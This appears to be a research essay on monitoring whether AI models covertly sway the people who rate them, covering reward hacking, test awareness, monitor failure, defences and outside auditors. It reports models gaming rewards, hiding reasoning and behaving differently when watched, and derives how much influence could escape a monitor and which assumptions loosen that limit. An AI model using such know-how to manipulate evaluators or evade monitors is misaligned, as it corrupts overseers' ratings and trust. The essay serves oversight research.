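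*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a flawed reward and tested it on 320 separate examples. The model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only four changed the other way, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so part of the fall may come from the model declining to commit to an answer. The style measures don't show whether human evaluators would have approved more of the answers.

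Monitors can fail in a similar way. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which a monitored score fell while the behaviour continued. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a monitor reading a model's written reasoning fell in some tasks even when training rewarded only task performance, and fell further when training also rewarded the monitor's score.

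### How each signal could lose its meaning

The approval-outcome gap is useful only if the model can't influence the outcome measure. In the earlier example, approval rose by eight points, and accuracy would have had to rise by 16 to explain that. Suppose accuracy didn't change, but the developer measured outcomes by surveying the same users later. If the model had also convinced them that things turned out well, the survey could show a 16-point improvement, and the gap would disappear.

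Measuring convergence can miss errors that evaluators share, because approval of a wrong answer can rise from 30% to 70% without changing pairwise agreement. Training that penalised only convergence would not discourage this kind of influence.

Rater drift is harder for a model to disguise, because the model can't change the anchor items. However, some developers may have the model explain outputs to the raters who judge them, including during tests. If the model explained anchor items more carefully than ordinary ones, raters would do well on the anchors but worse on everything else. How realistic this is depends partly on whether models can recognise a test.

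### How often models recognise tests

Current models can often tell a test from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, some from standard evaluations and some from real conversations. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family.

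The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because asking the question draws the model's attention to the issue. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. The real conversations came from public sources, which may differ from a developer's traffic.

Models mention that they might be under evaluation less often when no one asks, but the rate depends heavily on the setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which Astra continued 54,218 real coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra's rate was 41.1% at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. These figures include only awareness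 that the models put into words.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study of whether six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar real tasks. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, yet every model heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions. The real tasks only approximately matched the test, but the result suggests that a developer can't assume a model behaves slightly worse in real use than in tests.

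An informal experiment found the more familiar pattern, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the newer model's use of the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but the older model's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and this comparison covers one task.

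Developers' own reports are less clear about the effect on behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8's tendency to reason about grading had only modest effects on its behaviour.

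This reasoning can emerge without any training against a monitor. In research published in March 2026, OpenAI studied a stage of o3's training that rewarded only capabilities and came before any safety training. During that stage, the share of safety tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, later training reduced the share of samples with reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.

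These studies are mostly about coding and safety tests. None measured whether a model influences its human evaluators less when it recognises a test.

### How much influence could stay hidden?

Even a perfectly adaptive model faces a statistical limit. Suppose a monitor knows that evaluators would approve 70% of outputs without the model's influence, and it collects *n* independent ratings. The standard error of the approval rate is

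√(0.70 × 0.30 / *n*) ≈ 0.458/√*n*.

A one-sided test at the 5% level detects a shift of one standard error only about 26% of the time, but it detects a shift of three standard errors about 91% of the time. To stay hard to detect, the shift must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. The number of altered verdicts is *n* times the shift, so for a shift of one standard error it is

*n* × 0.458/√*n* = 0.458√*n*.

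| Ratings | Shift of one standard error | Altered verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | 46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.046 points | 458 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0046 points | 4,583 |

A hundredfold more ratings allow only tenfold more altered verdicts, and the share of verdicts that the model can alter falls tenfold.

A better test of the same verdicts can't remove this limit. When approval shifts by a small amount δ, the expected evidence from an e-process grows by about δ²/0.42 per rating, reaching *n*δ²/0.42 after *n* ratings. If δ is one standard error, this total is about 0.5 for any *n*. A standard inequality then implies that, for any test, the risks of a false alarm and of missing the shift add up to at least about 50%.

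Engineers have proved a similar square-root law for covert communication, in which a sender tries to hide that they are transmitting. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) states that the amount of information the sender can hide grows with the square root of the number of times the channel is used. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, add that the limit depends on the noise left after the observer has removed everything predictable. Someone monitoring evaluators could likewise reduce the number of altered verdicts that could stay hidden by accounting for differences in evaluators' severity and the difficulty of what they judge. Removing three-quarters of the variance would halve that number.

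The limit for ratings depends on several assumptions that may fail:

- **The monitor knows the baseline.** If it estimated the 70% from 10,000 earlier ratings, that estimate has its own standard error of 0.46 points. With a million new ratings, about 4,600 altered verdicts could then stay hidden instead of 458. Beyond that point, the hidden number grows almost in proportion to the number of ratings. If the model influenced evaluators from the first day, the baseline may be missing altogether.
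- **The ratings are independent.** If each evaluator gives 100 ratings and 5% of the variation comes from differences between evaluators, the limit for a million ratings rises from 458 to about 1,100.
- **The monitor tracks the right statistic.** An average can't reveal changes that cancel out, such as higher approval on one topic and lower approval on another.
- **All verdicts matter equally.** Forty-six altered verdicts among 10,000 routine ones may do little harm, but they could do a great deal if they included the reviews that decide whether to release the next model. Monitoring those reviews separately helps only if there are enough of them. With 20 reviews, the standard error is about 10 points.

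Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024) similarly note in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* that the engineering law may not hold when the observer is uncertain about the noise.

The formula gives the maximum influence that could stay hidden, not a forecast. To reach that limit by reasoning, a model would need to know the monitor's baseline and sample size and control its own influence very precisely. Training could bring a model close to the limit without that knowledge, because it penalises only the shifts that the monitor detects.

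### Defences and their costs

Keeping some outcome measures out of both training and release decisions protects their value as evidence, but it makes the model less useful. Assistants trained on hindsight feedback served shoppers better than those trained on immediate ratings. A developer could compromise by training on one kind of outcome, such as product returns, and reserving another, such as expert checks. Splitting a single kind of outcome at random gives weaker protection, because any flaw in the measure affects both halves.

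*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking how well a score agrees with independent judgments of quality on a fixed sample of work. If the agreement weakens while the average score rises, the score has become less trustworthy. But a fixed sample may stop representing current work, so the developer has to collect new judgments from time to time. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback also slows over-optimisation, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says the gains diminish with each round.

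Unpredictable sampling makes it difficult for a model to treat tests differently. The most secure method is to choose ordinary outputs at random after the model has written them, so that it can't adjust its answers to the selection. This is expensive, because checking 5% of a million outputs takes 50,000 expert reviews. Random sampling may also miss the few decisions that matter most. A developer can check all of those, but then the checks are predictable.

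When a developer has to construct tests, making them rare and similar to ordinary work helps. Suppose a model's estimates of how test-like inputs are follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use, with an AUROC of 0.89. If the model misclassifies 5% of real inputs as tests, it correctly classifies about 54% of tests. When only 1% of inputs are tests, nine in ten of the inputs it classifies as tests are real. A model that behaved well whenever it classified an input as a test would therefore behave well in many real cases.

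Randomised comparison groups provide a baseline that is always current. If a million ratings are split evenly between exposed and unexposed evaluators, a shift of one standard error corresponds to about 460 altered verdicts, a tenth of the number that could go undetected with the old baseline of 10,000 ratings. If only a tenth of the ratings come from unexposed evaluators, the figure is about 1,400. As with crossed re-rating, the developer has to keep recruiting new people, and the comparison can't detect influence that affects both groups equally.

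It is harder for a model to satisfy several independent signals at once than to satisfy one. If three monitors each detect a problem half the time and their failures are unrelated, at least one will detect it 87.5% of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, the figure remains 50%. Adding monitors also adds false alarms, and a model trained on all of them may learn to satisfy them all at once.

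OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation of real use and AI agents that search for failures. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), the company considers this combination more convincing than any single method. The main reason to combine the methods is that they have different weaknesses. Fixed tests cover only known risks, and a model may recognise them. The agents can find new failures but don't show how common those failures are in real use.

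## What should follow an alarm, and who can run the monitoring?

An alarm from any of these monitors means only that the ratings have changed more than chance would normally explain. Most alarms could have innocent causes, so a developer should start with the causes it can check in its own records. It needs new ratings only if the records don't account for the change.

### Working through the causes

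Suppose approval of a model's answers rises from 70% to 78% in the week after an update, when raters give 10,000 verdicts. The developer then makes five checks:

1. Data faults. The developer compares the raw records with the reported totals and finds that a software error recorded 435 approvals twice. Without the copies, approval is 77%. The developer fixes the error and recalculates.
2. Changes of staff or instructions. Among raters who worked both before and after the update, approval rose from 70% to 75%, so new raters account for two points. The developer adjusts for their severity. If the guidelines had changed too, randomly giving some raters the old version would show the effect.
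3. Changes in the mix of tasks. With each type of task weighted as it was before the update, the same raters' approval is 74%. Easier tasks account for one point, and the developer should report each type separately from now on.
4. A general change in standards. Raters approve one point more of the anchor items than before, which leaves three points unexplained. Fresh evaluators can take over some of the work while the regular raters retrain.
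5. Influence by the model. Crossed re-rating shows whether the extra approval comes only from evaluators who have worked with the model, and experts check whether the answers improved. If raters approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, accuracy must have risen by six points to earn the remaining three. If it didn't, the developer should withhold the update and have someone read the outputs to find out what won the approval.

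Real results would be less clear. If anchors make up 5% of the work, a week provides only 500 anchor verdicts, far too few to detect a one-point change. The causes can also overlap. For instance, if the developer hired the new raters to handle the easier tasks, how much of the change is attributed to each cause depends on which adjustment comes first.

The order matters because an undetected data fault would distort every later comparison. The order also saves money because the first three checks mostly use existing records, while crossed re-rating needs about 7,300 independent ratings in each of its four cells, or about 29,000 in total, to detect a three-point effect.

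An investigation should continue after it finds an innocent cause, because the model may also have changed verdicts. In the experiments with AI judges, blaming a change in the judge sometimes left a real fault in the system unreported. Working with the model can also shift evaluators' standards in general, so a shift like that may not be innocent.

### Acting before the cause is known

The developer has to decide what to do while the investigation continues. A response that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse needs less evidence than a more disruptive one.

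| Response | When to use it | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more ratings and check more outcomes | After any alarm that survives the data checks | Extra ratings and expert time |
| Bring in fresh evaluators | When staff and tasks don't explain the shift | Recruitment and training |
| Quarantine the affected ratings, keeping them out of training | When part of the shift remains unexplained | Slower training on less data |
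| Withhold the update | When outcomes suggest the approval is undeserved, or the decision is hard to reverse | Users wait for a better model |

Suppose withholding an update for a month costs $1 million, and releasing a manipulative model would do $10 million of damage. Withholding makes sense if the probability of manipulation is above 10%. If quarantining the ratings costs $50,000 and would prevent half the damage, it makes sense above 1%. These figures are invented, and the damage would be hard to price, but the example shows why a developer might quarantine ratings on much weaker evidence than it would need to withhold an update.

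False alarms also do less visible harm. The delayed update may fix a safety problem, and people who have investigated many false alarms may take the next one less seriously. But waiting for more ratings lets undeserved approvals accumulate. If three percentage points of the approval rate are undeserved, 10,000 verdicts a week add about 300 undeserved approvals to the records. Collecting 29,000 ratings at that pace would take about three weeks, and the records would by then contain about 900.

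### Ratings the developer has already collected

Suppose the alarm goes off six weeks after the update, when the developer has 60,000 new ratings. If 3% of them, or 1,800, are undeserved approvals, the developer can't tell which ones from the averages. It would have to discard all 60,000 to be sure of removing them. Discarding only the approvals would be worse, because only rejections would remain, including rejections of good answers.

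A cheaper option is for the developer to have fresh evaluators re-rate a random sample of answers, and then to look for what the wrongly approved answers have in common. If most of them contain phrases like "any experienced engineer", the developer can have people re-rate only the answers with such phrases. This fails if the influence takes many different forms.

Deleting distorted ratings does not repair a model that has already learned from them. A reward model trained on them would give higher scores to answers with the phrase, and a new model trained on those scores would use the phrase more often, so its evaluators would see it more often too. To undo this, the developer has to retrain from a version that predates the distorted ratings, which requires a record of which ratings went into which model.

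Distorted ratings can also corrupt the monitoring. An AI judge trained on them would tend to agree with the raters, and that agreement would look like independent confirmation.

### Who holds the data, and who is in it

Developers have the ratings, the history of model versions and the dates of changes to the guidelines. Users or employers often have the information about outcomes, such as whether advice worked or which code engineers later had to undo. Outsiders usually have neither kind of information. As Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* explains, they can read the analyses that developers choose to publish, or study public datasets of conversations, which contain more casual use than normal traffic.

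A developer can ask users about outcomes. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use and compare a person's answers across studies. That would provide some of the missing information, although someone the model has misled may sincerely report a good outcome.

Linking ratings to outcomes means keeping records on individual raters, who have good reason to object. A record that shows a rater's standards drifting could also help a manager decide whom to dismiss. Raters who fear this may start giving the verdicts they think the developer expects, which would hide real disagreement among them. The developer can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes, keeping the records away from anyone who decides on pay, and reporting results only for groups.

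Group reporting can miss influence on small groups, though. If every reported group must include at least 100 people, a vulnerable 2% of raters can appear as a separate group only when the developer has at least 5,000 raters. With fewer raters, the privacy rule would hide the narrow influence that is hardest to detect in an average.

### Analysing conversations without reading them

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use its models without exposing their conversations. A researcher writes questions such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. The tool groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group. Researchers see only the descriptions and counts, and the tool drops groups with too few conversations or accounts.

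In 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams design studies with the tool. The teams were from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say over what the teams published. METR's sample included conversations from before and after a model release, which allows the basic comparison a monitor of evaluators needs.

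The tool is less suited to the rest of the job. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), each study drew a separate sample, so nobody could follow the same people from one study to the next, and the pilot excluded business customers. The pilot also had no independent record of outcomes. Anthropic found it slow and expensive, which is a problem for ongoing monitoring.

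Errors are hard to catch because nobody can compare the descriptions with the conversations. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made them misleading. An alarm based on those results would have been caused by a data fault.

The tool also tends to exaggerate problems. If Claude is asked to criticise every conversation, it will find something to criticise in each one, and it can describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore warns against using these groups to measure how common a harm is. It recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, with an option for "nothing notable". An earlier check found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description, but it covered only conversation topics, not judgments about Claude's behaviour.

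Evidence on privacy is mixed. Anthropic gave researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they could not. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to require larger groups in future. But *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports an attack that used Clio's summaries to work out the disease of up to 71% of targeted users, twice the success rate of an attacker without the summaries. The summaries contained sensitive details even though the AI model had instructions to leave them out.

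These results do not necessarily conflict. The Imperial team worked with output that Anthropic's staff had already reviewed by hand, while the attack apparently targeted only the automated tool. Anthropic also argues that an attacker would struggle to expose someone by planting conversations, because the company samples randomly from very heavy traffic and reveals the sampling period only after a study. But if privacy depends partly on people checking every description, continuous monitoring will be expensive.

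### A standard record of each interaction

Investigators could compare records from different developers and employers more easily if they all used the same format. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a format for experts who use AI advice in fields such as medicine, lending and law. The title refers to how researchers linked smoking to lung cancer from patterns across many people, decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism.

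The format has eight fields:

- what the expert asked
- what the AI system recommended
- the reasons it gave
- how much harm a wrong recommendation could do
- whether the recommendation follows the relevant policy
- whether evidence supports the reasons
- whether the expert overrode the recommendation
- the revised recommendation, if there was one

An AI judge fills in the first six, comparing the recommendation and reasons with reference documents. Each record also includes the version of those documents that applied, so that a change of policy doesn't look like a change in the AI system.

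So far, only a small demonstration has tested this. It used 19 fictional rheumatology cases, each with treatment plans from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. The AI judge scored all 57 plans twice, and gave the same policy score 84% of the time and the same evidence score 81% of the time. The judge was fairly consistent, but Tempest-Walters leaves for later research whether the scores agree with those of human experts or are linked to patients' outcomes.

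A judge like this could reward a model for sounding well supported. On a scale from 1 to 3, it gave the specialists an average of 1.95 for evidence and GPT-4 an average of 2.11. Tempest-Walters attributes the specialists' lower score to their brief explanations and their use of evidence outside the guideline that the judge consulted.

The override field could help reveal manipulation. If experts overrode a model less often after an update but outcomes stayed the same, that would be a form of approval-outcome gap. But experts see the judge's scores before they decide, so a change in the judge could also change how often they override. The eight fields also omit who the expert was and how much she had used the model. Without that information, an investigator can't check for staff changes or compare exposed and unexposed evaluators.

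### Outside evaluators

A developer that monitors itself chooses the thresholds and decides when to accept an innocent explanation. It also has a reason to avoid alarms, because they can delay a release. Developers do gain from finding distorted ratings, which lead to worse models, but this incentive is weak because a model that wins approval also attracts customers. A developer could make its monitoring more credible by publishing its thresholds in advance and keeping a log of every alarm for outsiders to inspect.

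In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping that promise. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems in October. They cannot see customer data or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

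OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. These are short pilots with limited access, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will examine one large training run, and Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

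Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who object that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that the company pre-approves the employees they may speak to. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for these arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The critics are right that evaluators have less access than an employee would.

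METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But none of the outside assessments announced by November specifically covers influence on human evaluators. METR's broad role at Anthropic might allow it to study that, though the ban on customer data probably prevents it from seeing many users' ratings and outcomes. OpenAI's evaluators may have better access to such data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the company will share training and evaluation data where an assessment needs them.

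Short visits are also poorly suited to detecting slow changes in people's judgment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside researchers had six days on site to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. An investigation into manipulated raters would need months of records, and AI agents reading the outputs might be persuaded by the same arguments that swayed the raters.

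Evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them and on whether AI companies' staff feel free to talk to them. METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, Accenture, which is also its business partner. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about an alarm.

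### What drug safety has that AI evaluation lacks

Drug regulators face a similar problem, because some harms appear only after many people have taken a medicine. Regulators rely on spontaneous reports, active monitoring and legal authority over manufacturers.

Doctors and patients send drug regulators spontaneous reports of suspected side effects. AI has public incident databases, but Tempest-Walters notes that these contain only events visible enough for someone to report. This weakness is worse for manipulation, because a patient notices a rash even if she doesn't know which drug caused it, whereas most participants in the *AI Watchdog* experiment flagged none of the manipulative messages.

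Active monitoring doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Through its Sentinel system, the US Food and Drug Administration sends questions to insurers and health systems, which analyse their own records and return mostly summary results. Those records can show both who took a drug and who later went to hospital. Clio also leaves the data with its holder, but it covers only one company's conversations and doesn't connect them to what happened next. An equivalent for AI evaluation would need developers and employers to link ratings to outcomes through a shared code for each item, without pooling all their data.

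Regulators can also require a manufacturer to provide data, change a warning label or stop selling a drug. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish criticism, but they can't demand more access or block a release, and the American commitments are voluntary. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers to request information from developers of general-purpose models, which puts it closer to a drug regulator's position. The Act doesn't specifically require developers to check whether their models manipulate raters.

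Even a strong regulator would often have less time to gather evidence about a model than about a drug. A drug usually stays the same for years, so reports about it accumulate, but a developer may replace a model before anyone has enough data to detect a small effect. The regulator would have to require developers to keep old versions, baseline ratings and an unexposed comparison group from the start, because nobody can undo evaluators' exposure after an alarm.
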